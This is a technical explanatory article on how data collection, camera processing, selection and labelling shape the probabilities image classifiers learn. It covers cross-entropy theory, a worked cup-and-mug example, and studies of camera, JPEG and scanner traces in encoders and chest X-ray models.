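# How data collection and labelling shape what image classifiers learn

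## What an image classifier is trained to estimate

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "mug", "school bus" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by fitting the function to a collection of labelled pictures. People use classifiers to inspect parts in factories, read medical scans and pick out pedestrians for self-driving cars.

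To make a training image, someone records a scene with a device, which processes the signal. A person or a program then crops the picture to size, selects it for the collection, and labels it with a word. This whole process, from the scene to the labelled training image, is the *pipeline*. The network receives only the pixels and labels, and it can use anything that connects them, whether the connection comes from the object or from the camera. How much a trained classifier relies on each depends first on the quantity that training minimises.

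### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, has three brightness values at each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Call the list x. The network turns x, through many layers of arithmetic, into one score per class. Scores can have any size and sign, so a last step, the *softmax*, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. If ℓ(y) is the score of class y, the output for that class is

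f(y | x) = exp ℓ(y) / Σ exp ℓ(y′),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Scores of 2 for mug, 1 for cup and 0 for bowl become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training also needs a measure of how bad an output is, usually the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the output for the labelled class. If the picture in the example is labelled "mug", the loss is 0.41; if it is labelled "bowl", the loss is 2.41. The training algorithm computes the average loss over a batch of labelled pictures, shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The loss is calculated from the label, whatever the object is, so if an annotator labelled a picture of a mug "cup", the loss falls when the output for "cup" rises.

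Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the noun categories of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean the 1000-class subset used in an annual competition that began in 2010. The 2012 edition had 1,431,167 images from Flickr and other search engines, with one label per image. "ImageNet accuracy" normally means the share of test images on which a classifier's top class matches that label.

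### What minimises the loss

Suppose 100 training pictures are identical pixel for pixel, and annotators labelled 70 of them "mug" and 30 "cup". The network must give the same output for all 100. An output of 0.99 for "mug" gives an average loss of 1.39, because the loss on each of the 30 pictures labelled "cup" is very large. An output of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69. An output of 0.7 gives 0.61, the lowest possible average loss.

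The general argument takes a few lines. Fix x, and write q(y) for p(y | x), the probability that a picture with those pixels carries the label y under the distribution that supplied the training data. The expected loss at x is −Σ q(y) log f(y), which splits into two parts:

−Σ q(y) log f(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / f(y)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the labels. It does not contain f, so training cannot reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far f is from q. Since log z never exceeds z − 1, the sum Σ q(y) log [f(y) / q(y)] is at most Σ f(y) − Σ q(y) = 0. The divergence is this sum with its sign reversed, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when f equals q for every class. The best output at x is therefore p(y | x). The loss over the whole distribution is the average of these losses over all x, so a function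 flexible enough to take the right value at every x minimizes it by returning p(y | x) everywhere.

Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved this result for cross-entropy and squared error in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, and traced the two-class version to a 1973 textbook. They complained that people expected outputs near zero or one and took intermediate values as a sign of insufficient training, when these values may mean that the classes overlap. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) derives the same minimiser using a Lagrange multiplier.

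*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) lists the conditions under which a modern network's output equals p(y | x). The family of functions that the network can represent must contain the optimum. Training must reach the global minimum of the loss over the full distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data. The equality holds at a given point only if the training distribution has nonzero density there and the functions are continuous.

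No real network meets all of these conditions. Almost no photograph occurs twice, so a network can't learn a proportion from 100 identical copies, and its estimates depend on how it generalises from one image to similar ones. Richard and Lippmann tested how much such gaps matter on artificial problems with a single input number, where they knew the true probabilities. With 4,000 samples per class and 24 hidden units (the network's internal nodes), the outputs followed the true curve closely. They were less accurate with 1,000 samples, and worse again with four hidden units. The largest errors came at inputs with few training samples nearby, where one type of network behaved erratically and another gave outputs near zero whatever the true probability was. So p(y | x) is best thought of as a target that training moves the outputs towards, most strongly where the data are dense, and how close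 today's networks come to it has to be measured.

### How the pipeline enters the probability

It is easy to take p(y | x) for a fact about what mugs look like. It is a fact about a distribution of labelled images, and the pipeline made that distribution:

scene → capture → cropping → selection → labelling → training pair (x, y).

*Capture* covers the device that takes the image, its settings and its built-in processing. Cropping determines how much of the surroundings remains. *Selection* is any step, human or automatic, that decides which candidates enter the dataset. Labelling assigns the label y. Each step can leave a *trace*, a pattern in the pixels that comes from the pipeline rather than the object. A trace helps lower the loss only if it improves prediction of the label beyond what is possible from the object alone.

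For selection the effect has an exact form. Let s(x, y) be the chance that the dataset keeps a candidate with pixels x and label y. A candidate with pixels x then has label y and gets through with probability p(y | x) s(x, y). Dividing by the chance that a candidate with those pixels gets through at all gives

p(y | x, selected) = p(y | x) s(x, y) / Σ p(y′ | x) s(x, y′).

Selection can depend on a label that annotators add afterwards, because a search for "mug" returns pictures that they will mostly label "mug".

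If s depends only on the pixels, it is the same for every class, so it factors out of the sum and cancels. For example, discarding all blurred photographs, whatever they show, leaves p(y | x) unchanged for the sharp ones. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proves that selection preserves the conditional probabilities if and only if selection and label are independent given the features.

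Selection does change which images the classifier is trained on. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, points out that the estimates become more precise where more examples are selected and less precise where fewer are. In one experiment on a table of personal records, people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. Logistic regression, which is a two-class softmax on linear scores, did worse on this biased sample than on a fair one, but the difference shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, a cruder method that treats the features as independent within each class, got worse as the biased sample grew. The cancellation applies to the true probabilities, so a model too rigid to represent them may not benefit from it.

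Zadrozny also requires x to include everything the selection depended on, which is hard to achieve with photographs. Search engines find pictures partly by the text around them, and that text is closely related to the label but is not in the pixels.

### Cups, mugs and a studio camera

In an invented example, a dataset contains equal numbers of cup and mug photographs. One photograph shows a vessel whose shape is twice as common among mugs as among cups. A studio camera took 80% of the cup photographs and 20% of the mug photographs, and within each class the choice of camera was unrelated to shape. The studio camera leaves a faint noise pattern that no person would notice.

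Consider 300 photographs of vessels with this shape. Since the shape favours mugs two to one, 100 show cups and 200 show mugs.

| Camera | Cups | Mugs | Share that are cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 80 | 40 | 2/3 |
| Other | 20 | 160 | 1/9 |
| Both together | 100 | 200 | 1/3 |

A classifier that cannot detect the noise pattern should output 1/3 for "cup". If it can detect the pattern and the photograph came from the studio camera, it should output 2/3. The odds of cup to mug are 1 to 2 based on shape alone, and the camera evidence multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, giving 2 to 1.

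This is correct within the dataset, where two thirds of the studio photographs with that shape show cups. Choosing the more likely class from both shape and camera gets 240 of the 300 photographs right, compared with 200 from shape alone. The average loss is 0.46 with the trace and 0.64 without it, so training favours the network that uses the trace. The improvement will also appear on a test set split off at random from the same collection.

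If the trained classifier is used in a shop where the two cameras take turns photographing everything, camera and class are unrelated, and a vessel of this shape is a cup one time in three whichever camera took the picture. The classifier still gives the studio pictures a 2/3 probability of showing a cup. It gets 150 of 300 right, while the shape-only classifier still gets 200, and its average loss rises to 0.84. The network hasn't changed, but it estimates a probability that held for the process that produced the training set, and a different process now produces the pictures.

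Selection could have produced the same table. Suppose there were 600 candidate photographs, with 100 cups and 200 mugs from each camera, so that camera and class started out unrelated. If a curator kept 80% of the studio cups and of the other camera's mugs, and 20% of the rest, the remaining counts would match the table. For a studio picture, the selection formula gives the probability of a cup as (1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 2/3. Nobody could tell from the finished dataset whether the photographers or the curator had caused the association between camera and class, and training gives the same result either way.

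Real photographs can contain cues of this sort. *Computer Vision*, a chapter of an online textbook on causal inference, reproduces an ImageNet picture of a Staffordshire bull terrier puppy with a Czech breeder's web address in the corner and a person's hands around the dog. If many pictures of the breed came from that breeder, the address would predict the label. The chapter presents this as a possibility and does not measure whether any network relies on the address. It distinguishes P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to occur, from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone makes X occur. The address could raise the first probability for the breed but not the second, because pasting it onto a picture of a Boston terrier does not change the dog's breed.

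### Correcting for class frequency

One mismatch between training and use has a cheap repair. Sometimes only the proportions of the classes differ, which is what happens when s depends on y alone. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, a paper from 2002, give the example of a medical study that recruits as many patients with a disease as without it, although the disease is much rarer in the clinic. Write r(y) for the frequency of class y in the new setting divided by its frequency in training. The corrected output is

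new p(y | x) = r(y) p(y | x) / Σ r(y′) p(y′ | x).

A classifier trained on equal numbers of cups and mugs gives an image a 1/3 probability of being a cup. In a café where 90% of these vessels are mugs, r, the new frequency divided by the training frequency, is 0.2 for cups and 1.8 for mugs, so the corrected probability is about 0.05. Richard and Lippmann described this correction in 1991. Saerens and colleagues added a method for when the new frequencies are unknown. It corrects the outputs on the new cases using a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They tested it on three medical datasets, training on balanced classes and testing on cases where one class made up 20%. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders. On breast cancer, it rose by less than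 one percentage point from 91.3%.

The method assumes that the images within each class look as they did before, and the studio camera violates that assumption. If cups are still half of all vessels in the shop where the cameras take turns, both ratios are one and the formula still returns 2/3.

To undo the camera's influence, one would have to reweight the training pictures themselves. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) defines each picture's weight as the overall chance of being kept divided by the chance of being kept for a picture with those pixels and that label. In the curator's dataset, the weight is 0.5/0.8 for a studio cup and 0.5/0.2 for a studio mug, so the 80 cups count as 50 and the 40 mugs as 100, which returns the share of cups to one third. This correction works only if the chances of being kept are known. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*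 notes that estimating them class by class requires labels that usually do not exist for the pictures left out.

### Encoders, linear probes and captions

Many current systems consist of two parts. An *encoder* turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a small classifier turns the embedding into class scores. A supervised encoder is a network trained on class labels as just described, with its last layer then removed. A self-supervised encoder is trained without class labels. *PhiJEPA* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The network can learn to give similar embeddings to different views of the same picture, or it can learn to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. Both methods remove labelling from the encoder's training, but what the encoder learns still depends on how the images were captured, cropped and selected.

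A *linear probe* is the standard way to find out what an embedding contains. The procedure in *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, is to freeze the encoder f, compute z = f(x) for each image, and fit a logistic regression to z. This can be done with little data, and one of the ImageNet probes in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses 50 training images per class. Strong encoders score very well, with *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reporting 89.3% on ImageNet. Small differences between published scores mean little, though. *PhiJEPA* reports 70.8% for a retrained copy of an encoder that scored 72.9% in its original paper, which used its own protocol. The probe also minimises cross-entropy, so its target is p(y | z) under the data used to fit it. A high score means that the information is in the embedding in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but a classifier built on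 the same encoder may not use it. The label y can be anything, so a researcher can probe for the camera that took the image as well as for the mug in it.

Contrastive vision-language models learn from captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training raises the similarity between the embedding of each image and that of its own caption, relative to the other captions in the batch. To classify, the user writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a mug", and takes the phrase whose embedding lies closest to that of the image. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, work out what the similarity a⟨v, w⟩ between an image embedding v and a text embedding w comes to estimate, a being a scaling factor:

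exp(a⟨v, w⟩) / Z = p(text | image) / p(text),

where Z depends on the image alone. A softmax over the class phrases cancels Z, and what remains is the probability of each phrase given the image, with the frequencies adjusted as if all the phrases were equally common. That is the correction of Saerens and colleagues once more, with equal new frequencies. So the argument about cross-entropy carries over to CLIP, except that the caption somebody put on the web takes the place of the annotator's label. People do not caption a photograph of a mug only with the word "mug".

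### Two readings of the output

An output of 2/3 for "cup" can be read in two ways. On the *conditional-probability reading*, it estimates how likely the label "cup" is, given these pixels, under the pipeline that made the training data. On the *object-recognition reading*, it is a degree of confidence that the object in the scene is a cup, whatever process produced the image. Russakovsky and colleagues use "object recognition" as the general term for classification and detection, and object recognition is what people want from a classifier.

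The two readings agree most of the time. The object is usually the best single clue to the label, so a good estimate of p(y | x) from a careful pipeline will mostly name objects. Where the readings disagree, the derivation supports the conditional-probability one. But the derivation establishes only what the network is trained to estimate. On a finite training set, many functions reach nearly the same loss, some by using shape and others by using a camera trace, and the network's design influences which of them training finds. If the networks people build tend to learn functions that track objects, their outputs may carry over to data from other pipelines better than the cup-and-mug arithmetic suggests. Three tests bear on whether they do.

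A classifier's output seems to follow the dataset's label even where that label departs from the object. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked people to mark every plausible label on ImageNet's test photographs. Those labelled "desktop computer" nearly always show other ImageNet classes too, including a monitor in 87% of cases and a keyboard in 78%. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's choice 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, and Beyer and colleagues concluded that models exploit biases in the labelling. The models may instead be naming the most prominent thing in the picture, but that explanation is much weaker for ImageNet's near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

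In the same paper, when a recent model and the ImageNet label disagreed and only one was right, the model was right more often. Both the object-recognition reading and the conditional-probability reading predict this. An estimate of p(y | x) pools the labels of many similar pictures, so annotators' occasional mistakes average out. The two readings predict different results only where labelling errors are systematic, because those errors do not average out.

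A researcher can test whether a classifier recognises objects or estimates p(y | x) by keeping the scene the same and changing only the camera, compression or crop. If the classifier recognises objects, its output should hardly change unless the alteration hides the object. If it estimates p(y | x), its output should shift towards a label whenever the trace left by the alteration was associated with that label in training. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity between two images' embeddings depends on their JPEG compression and camera model as well as their content. Such a shift is therefore possible, though a trace in the embedding may not affect the predicted class.

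A classifier can also be tested on images made by a different process from the one that produced its training data. This difference is called a *distribution shift*, and in the vessel example it reduced accuracy from 80% to 50%. This test is the closest to practical use and the hardest to interpret. Accuracy can fall because a useful trace is gone, because the new images are harder, because the class proportions have changed, or because the training data contained few similar images. Stable accuracy can also be misleading, since two collections drawn from the same website may share photographers and habits. The result is most informative when the researchers know which step of the pipeline changed and have kept the others fixed.

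## What classifiers keep about the camera

The studio camera in the cup-and-mug example could mislead a real classifier only if its noise pattern left a trace in the embedding and that trace was strong enough to change the predicted class. Ramos and colleagues looked for both effects in 47 encoders that other groups had trained.

Of these, 24 are contrastive vision-language models, including versions of CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and SigLIP. Another 11 are supervised encoders trained on ImageNet labels. The other 12, from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 families, are self-supervised. Each group contains convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture, and transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare them.

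The team examined traces left by processing that software can apply to any image file, such as JPEG compression, and traces left by the camera and its settings. To study the camera traces, researchers need photographs that still carry their Exif data, the record a camera writes into the file. Most datasets lack this data, so the team collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs dated from January 2000 to August 2024, with at most ten per user for any month. They also made PairCams, which has 1,460 photographs of 730 scenes. They shot each scene once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle, without flash and with both devices on automatic.

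### Reading the camera from the embedding

In the first experiment, the researchers gave every ImageNet training picture a randomly chosen processing setting and fitted a linear probe to predict that setting. Because the choice was random, the subject of the picture could not help the probe. The options were six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour detail), three strengths of sharpening, three sizes (original, half and double), and four types of interpolation, which calculates new pixel values when a picture changes size.

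The best contrastive vision-language models scored above 80% at predicting JPEG settings, sharpening and size, where guessing would score 17%, 33% and 33%. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Supervised ConvNeXt encoders also scored high, and self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest.

The make of a camera is harder to test, because nobody can assign it at random after a picture is taken. People photograph birds with long lenses and lunch with phones, so a probe could guess the make from the subject. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each FlickrExif picture. With that much hidden, encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet classes. The researchers also kept any photographer from appearing in both the training and test sets. Random guessing among the nine makes would score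 11.1%. Every contrastive vision-language model scored above 20%, and some passed 30%. Some supervised encoders fell short of 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. These figures come from the corrected version of the paper, which crops pictures identically for all encoders and masks them after cropping.

Accuracy rose when the researchers removed the mask, which shows that subject and camera are correlated on Flickr and that an unmasked test would have overstated the trace of the camera. Even the visible border may show whether a picture was taken outdoors, and some makes belong largely to different decades, so a probe may partly detect the picture's age. The evidence that encoders retain processing settings is very strong, because the settings were random and the scores were far above chance. The evidence for camera make is good, but the trace is fainter.

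A probe can find information that has little effect on how similar two embeddings are, so the team also looked at each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. In one CLIP model, 70.0% of these neighbours came from the same kind of device as the photograph, either a phone or a dedicated camera. The figure was 59.0% for a SigLIP model, 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 53.1% for a supervised transformer. Equal numbers of the two kinds would give about 50% by chance. These pictures were not masked, so some of the clustering must come from what people photograph with phones.

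### Five versions of a training set

To test whether processing traces affect the predicted class, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test picture the most common label among the training pictures most similar to it (the ten most similar for ImageNet). In the five setups below, A is the test picture's processing setting and B is a different setting.

| Setup | Training pictures of the correct class | All other training pictures |
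|---|---|---|
| All-same | A | A |
| All-diff | B | B |
| Pos-same | A | B |
| Neg-same | B | A |
| Uniform | Random | Random |

In all-same, the baseline, every picture has the same setting, so only content can separate the classes. All-diff isolates the effect of a mismatch in setting between training and test pictures, which most robustness tests measure. This mismatch gives no class an advantage. In pos-same, only the correct class shares the test picture's setting, so any similarity due to processing helps. In neg-same, every class except the correct one shares it. The difference in accuracy between pos-same and neg-same shows how much the processing trace alone can change predictions. In uniform, processing varies but is unrelated to class.

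Accuracy was typically slightly below the baseline in the all-diff and uniform settings. Pos-same and neg-same changed it much more. The effect was largest for JPEG compression, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. Contrastive vision-language models were the most sensitive, and self-supervised encoders were the least.

Neg-same is an extreme arrangement, since the experimenters must know the correct answer to build it and need a new training set for each test picture. A nearest-neighbour classifier also cannot learn to ignore a trace, whereas a trained final layer can give it little weight. The experiment therefore shows that processing can override content in an embedding's distances, but the uniform result suggests that it seldom does so when processing and class are unrelated.

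PairCams allows a similar test with unaltered photographs. The query is a photograph from one type of device, and the task is to find the photograph of the same scene from the other type. If all the wrong candidates also come from the other type, the device gives none of them an advantage over the true match. If they come from the query's own type, they share device traces with the query that the true match lacks. Every encoder did worse in the second case. One encoder found nearly every match in the first case but fewer than 85% in the second.

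Phones and older cameras also differ visibly, for example in colour and depth of field, so this result doesn't necessarily come from traces too faint to notice. Finding one particular scene requires finer distinctions than telling a bicycle from a bus, so a shift that changes which picture is nearest may not change the predicted class.

### Why some encoders keep more than others

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the traces remain because of weak *augmentation*, the random alteration of pictures during training. Self-supervised methods typically blur pictures and change their colours heavily, and any fine pixel patterns that this destroys are of little use for matching views of the same picture. Contrastive vision-language training usually alters pictures much less.

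To test whether weak augmentation explains these traces, the team trained a CLIP-type model on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. They trained it both from scratch and from an already trained model. The augmentations greatly reduced how accurately probes could identify an image's processing and how much that processing affected the predicted class. They reduced the camera traces less, and less consistently. Weak augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP models are also trained without heavy augmentation, yet they hold less information about JPEG compression than other contrastive models.

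*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, argues that encoders learn the traces because they help predict labels. The team measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (one determines the other). It was 0.047 in the 1000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the full collection. Encoders trained on the full collection held more information about processing, and processing affected their predictions more, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

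So the team created the association themselves by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's pictures with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings. As the share rose, networks trained on these pictures encoded more information about JPEG settings, and also about resizing, camera make and aperture, which the team had not tied to the classes. Strong associations lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set and raised it on test pictures with the same link between class and compression. These results match the cup-and-mug arithmetic, which predicts lower accuracy in the shop and higher accuracy on a random split of the original collection.

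When the training images had entirely random JPEG settings, the probe for those settings scored close to chance, lower than it did for a network trained on unaltered ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues infer that ordinary ImageNet contains associations between JPEG settings and classes that a network can use. But random recompression also exposes the network to every setting in every class, so it is a form of augmentation. In another test, they trained a network on synthetic pictures all saved with the same JPEG settings, so compression could not predict the class. A probe still identified the JPEG settings of test pictures 29.9% of the time, against 17% by chance. The team suspects that the image generator reproduced traces from its own training pictures. Networks may also keep some fine detail unless training discourages this.

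Camera settings are also associated with what captions describe. The team sorted captions from LAION, a web-scale collection, into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained CLIP-type models on three sets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the association between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type interfered most with retrieval in the models trained on the set with the strongest association, which were also the worst at recognising ImageNet classes.

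A trace can also be present early in a network and fade later. In a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, probes could already predict an image's processing accurately from the output of the second of five blocks of layers. Their accuracy fell in the deeper blocks, where the network separates the classes, after ordinary ImageNet training, but kept rising when JPEG setting and class were strongly associated in the training data.

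### Shampoo bottles and five phones

When the camera predicts the label perfectly, a network may learn to recognise only the camera. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) trained networks to use slight differences in batch-code printing, which even trained experts struggle to see, to tell which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle. Four people took 3,090 photographs in one room with five models of phone, and each person photographed equal numbers of bottles from each manufacturer with each phone.

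With all phones and both manufacturers in the training set, five network designs reached 93% to 98% accuracy on a balanced test set. The researchers then removed training photographs so that one manufacturer's bottles appeared only in iPhone and Samsung pictures and the other's only in Huawei and Redmi pictures. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. One of these networks assigned every iPhone and Samsung test picture to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second. It was right 54% of the time on pictures from a fifth phone that was absent from training.

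Networks trained only on iPhone and Samsung pictures scored 89% to 96% across all five phones when each training phone had photographed both manufacturers' products. Using few phones is therefore not a problem in itself. In the training set where the phone identified the manufacturer, the networks could have reached equally low loss by reading the batch code or by recognising the phone. They learned to recognise the phone, which another test had shown was faster to learn.

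Jackson and colleagues went on to ask what identified the phones, eliminating candidates one at a time:

- **Colour.** With hue, saturation, contrast and brightness randomised, a ResNet-34 still named the phone correctly 99.2% of the time. Greyscale pictures gave similar results.
- **Lens distortion.** This would shift the printed dots, so the researchers reduced each picture to a black-and-white mask of the dots. Four networks fell to between 19% and 27%, near the 20% expected from guessing. The fifth, VGG16, reached 38%, so the masks may have retained some clue.
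- **Chromatic aberration.** These coloured fringes, which in other work revealed where in the frame a patch came from, appear at the edges of objects. But networks could recognise phones from flat, empty areas too.
- **Fine texture.** Patches of 32 by 32 pixels were enough for accuracies of 67% to 95%.
- **Sensor noise.** Each sensor has a fixed pattern of more and less sensitive pixels, which differs between the left and right of the frame. A ResNet-34 trained on left halves scored 99.2% on right halves, so it could not have depended on memorising that pattern.

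That leaves the phones' processing, such as sharpening, filtering and compression, as the most likely source. The researchers do not consider this conclusive, because they lacked full details of the phones' software. This explanation does fit the later finding that compression and sharpening affect predictions more than interpolation does.

### Exposure and lighting

The way a picture is taken can change a classifier's prediction even when camera and label are not associated, because the picture may be unlike those in training. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined 13 popular datasets and found that people had taken 50% to 80% of the pictures with automatic settings, so most are probably well exposed. They then photographed everyday objects with one Canon camera at two light levels, varying shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity (ISO) to produce 37,558 pictures.

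All 23 classifiers were most accurate on well-exposed pictures and did worse on dark and bright ones. Some of the larger models still did surprisingly well on these, and one CLIP-type model was right more than 70% of the time on pictures that were almost entirely black or white.

Many combinations of camera settings give the same exposure and nearly identical photographs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped these photographs and called a group inconsistent if the standard deviation of a model's scores exceeded their mean. If a right answer scores one, a wrong answer zero, and p is the share of right answers, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is √((1 − p)/p), which exceeds one only when p is below one half. A scene that a model got right six times in ten would therefore not count as inconsistent. Even for the five best models, nearly 10% of groups were inconsistent, so small differences in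 noise or focus do change predictions. The experiment used only one camera, so the effect of changing the sensor remains untested.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and rephotographed them under many settings, with the room lights on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. A ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures but 32.2% on photographs taken with automatic exposure. It averaged 50.2% over all the manual settings, so automatic exposure seems to have suited the screen badly. With the best manual setting it scored 80.1%, which is an upper limit because the researchers chose that setting by its accuracy on the test pictures. The largest DINOv2 model scored 84.3% even with automatic exposure.

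Screens emit light and most objects do not, so in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) made a second set of 192,000 photographs, showing non-luminous subjects under six kinds of lighting. They also proposed taking several photographs at different camera settings and keeping the one on which the model is most confident. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that a CLIP model scored 87.6% on the original images but, with automatic exposure, 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the non-luminous ones. Choosing settings by confidence raised the latter two scores to 82.5% and 61.1%. Accuracy mostly fell when Im and colleagues added digital changes of brightness and colour to methods that adapt a model to automatic-exposure photographs, presumably because software cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

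These are the largest effects of capture on the predicted class, but they provide little evidence about traces. An overexposed photograph also gives a person less information, and both the conditional-probability reading and the object-recognition reading allow for worse answers when the object is hard to make out.

### How often the class changes in ordinary use

Stojnić and colleagues give figures for both the presence of traces and their effect in a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet. The last column gives figures for the same network trained with added colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring.

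| Measure | Chance | Usual training | Added augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Probe accuracy, resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Probe accuracy, camera make | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Pos-same/neg-same accuracy gap, JPEG | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Pos-same/neg-same accuracy gap, resizing | – | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| PairCams retrieval gap | – | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

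The traces are clearly present, but even setups designed to maximize their effect changed accuracy by only a few points. For this network, the effect should be smaller still in an ordinary collection, where processing and class are only weakly associated. The result does not carry over to contrastive vision-language models, which are more sensitive.

The added augmentation lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points but raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain may have little to do with cameras, since greyscale conversion and blurring also make a network less dependent on colour and texture.

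In the test closest to everyday use, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024, *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*) photographed five cups and mugs with six webcams, at five distances and against three backgrounds, and classified the 4,650 pictures with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For three webcams with similar fields of view, they compared the top class for matching pictures from each pair of cameras. It was the same for 81% to 86% of pictures against a plain background, but for only 37% to 51% against the most cluttered one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, fell less steeply, from 0.49–0.56 to 0.25–0.43.

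Against the cluttered background, the network labelled one vessel "cup" in 58% of one webcam's pictures and never "coffee mug". With another webcam, it labelled the vessel "cup" in 2% of pictures and "coffee mug" in 40%. Such reversals happened mostly where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, so a small change in the picture could change the label. The background could matter more than the camera. For all three webcams, the network labelled this vessel "cup" in at least 91% of pictures against the plain background and in none against the second background.

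Brown and colleagues took one photograph for each combination of camera, resolution, vessel, distance and background, and swapped cameras between sets. They didn't repeat shots with the same camera, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the device and how much from slight changes in position or light. The study is good evidence that close classifications can change when someone changes the webcam. It doesn't show that the network had learned to associate a type of camera with mugs. To learn that, the network would need training pictures in which device and label were correlated, as they can be in hospital X-ray archives.

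## X-ray scanners that predict the diagnosis

In a hospital, the choice of X-ray machine depends partly on how ill the patient is. Someone who can walk goes to the radiology department and stands in front of a fixed machine. If a patient is too unstable for the trip, a technician wheels a portable machine to the bed. Portable machines are therefore used on sicker patients, and any trace they leave in the pixels predicts disease. Pooling images from several hospitals also links traces in the pixels to disease, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are and in their scanners, software and habits.

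In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that both the X-ray machine and the rate of pneumonia labels varied by hospital department. Most of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were taken on portable machines. Of these, 41.1% from inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted brightness and distinctive text. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they later looked through the images themselves.

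The differences between hospitals were much larger. Of the Mount Sinai pictures, 34.2% had pneumonia labels, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% from a network of Indiana hospitals. Technicians also put a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens often looked different at different hospitals.

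### Labels taken from radiology reports

Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% comes from the labelling. The NIH X-rays are a public collection called ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients and labels for 14 findings. Software takes the labels from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. It breaks each sentence into its grammatical parts and applies handwritten rules to pick out statements that a finding is present.

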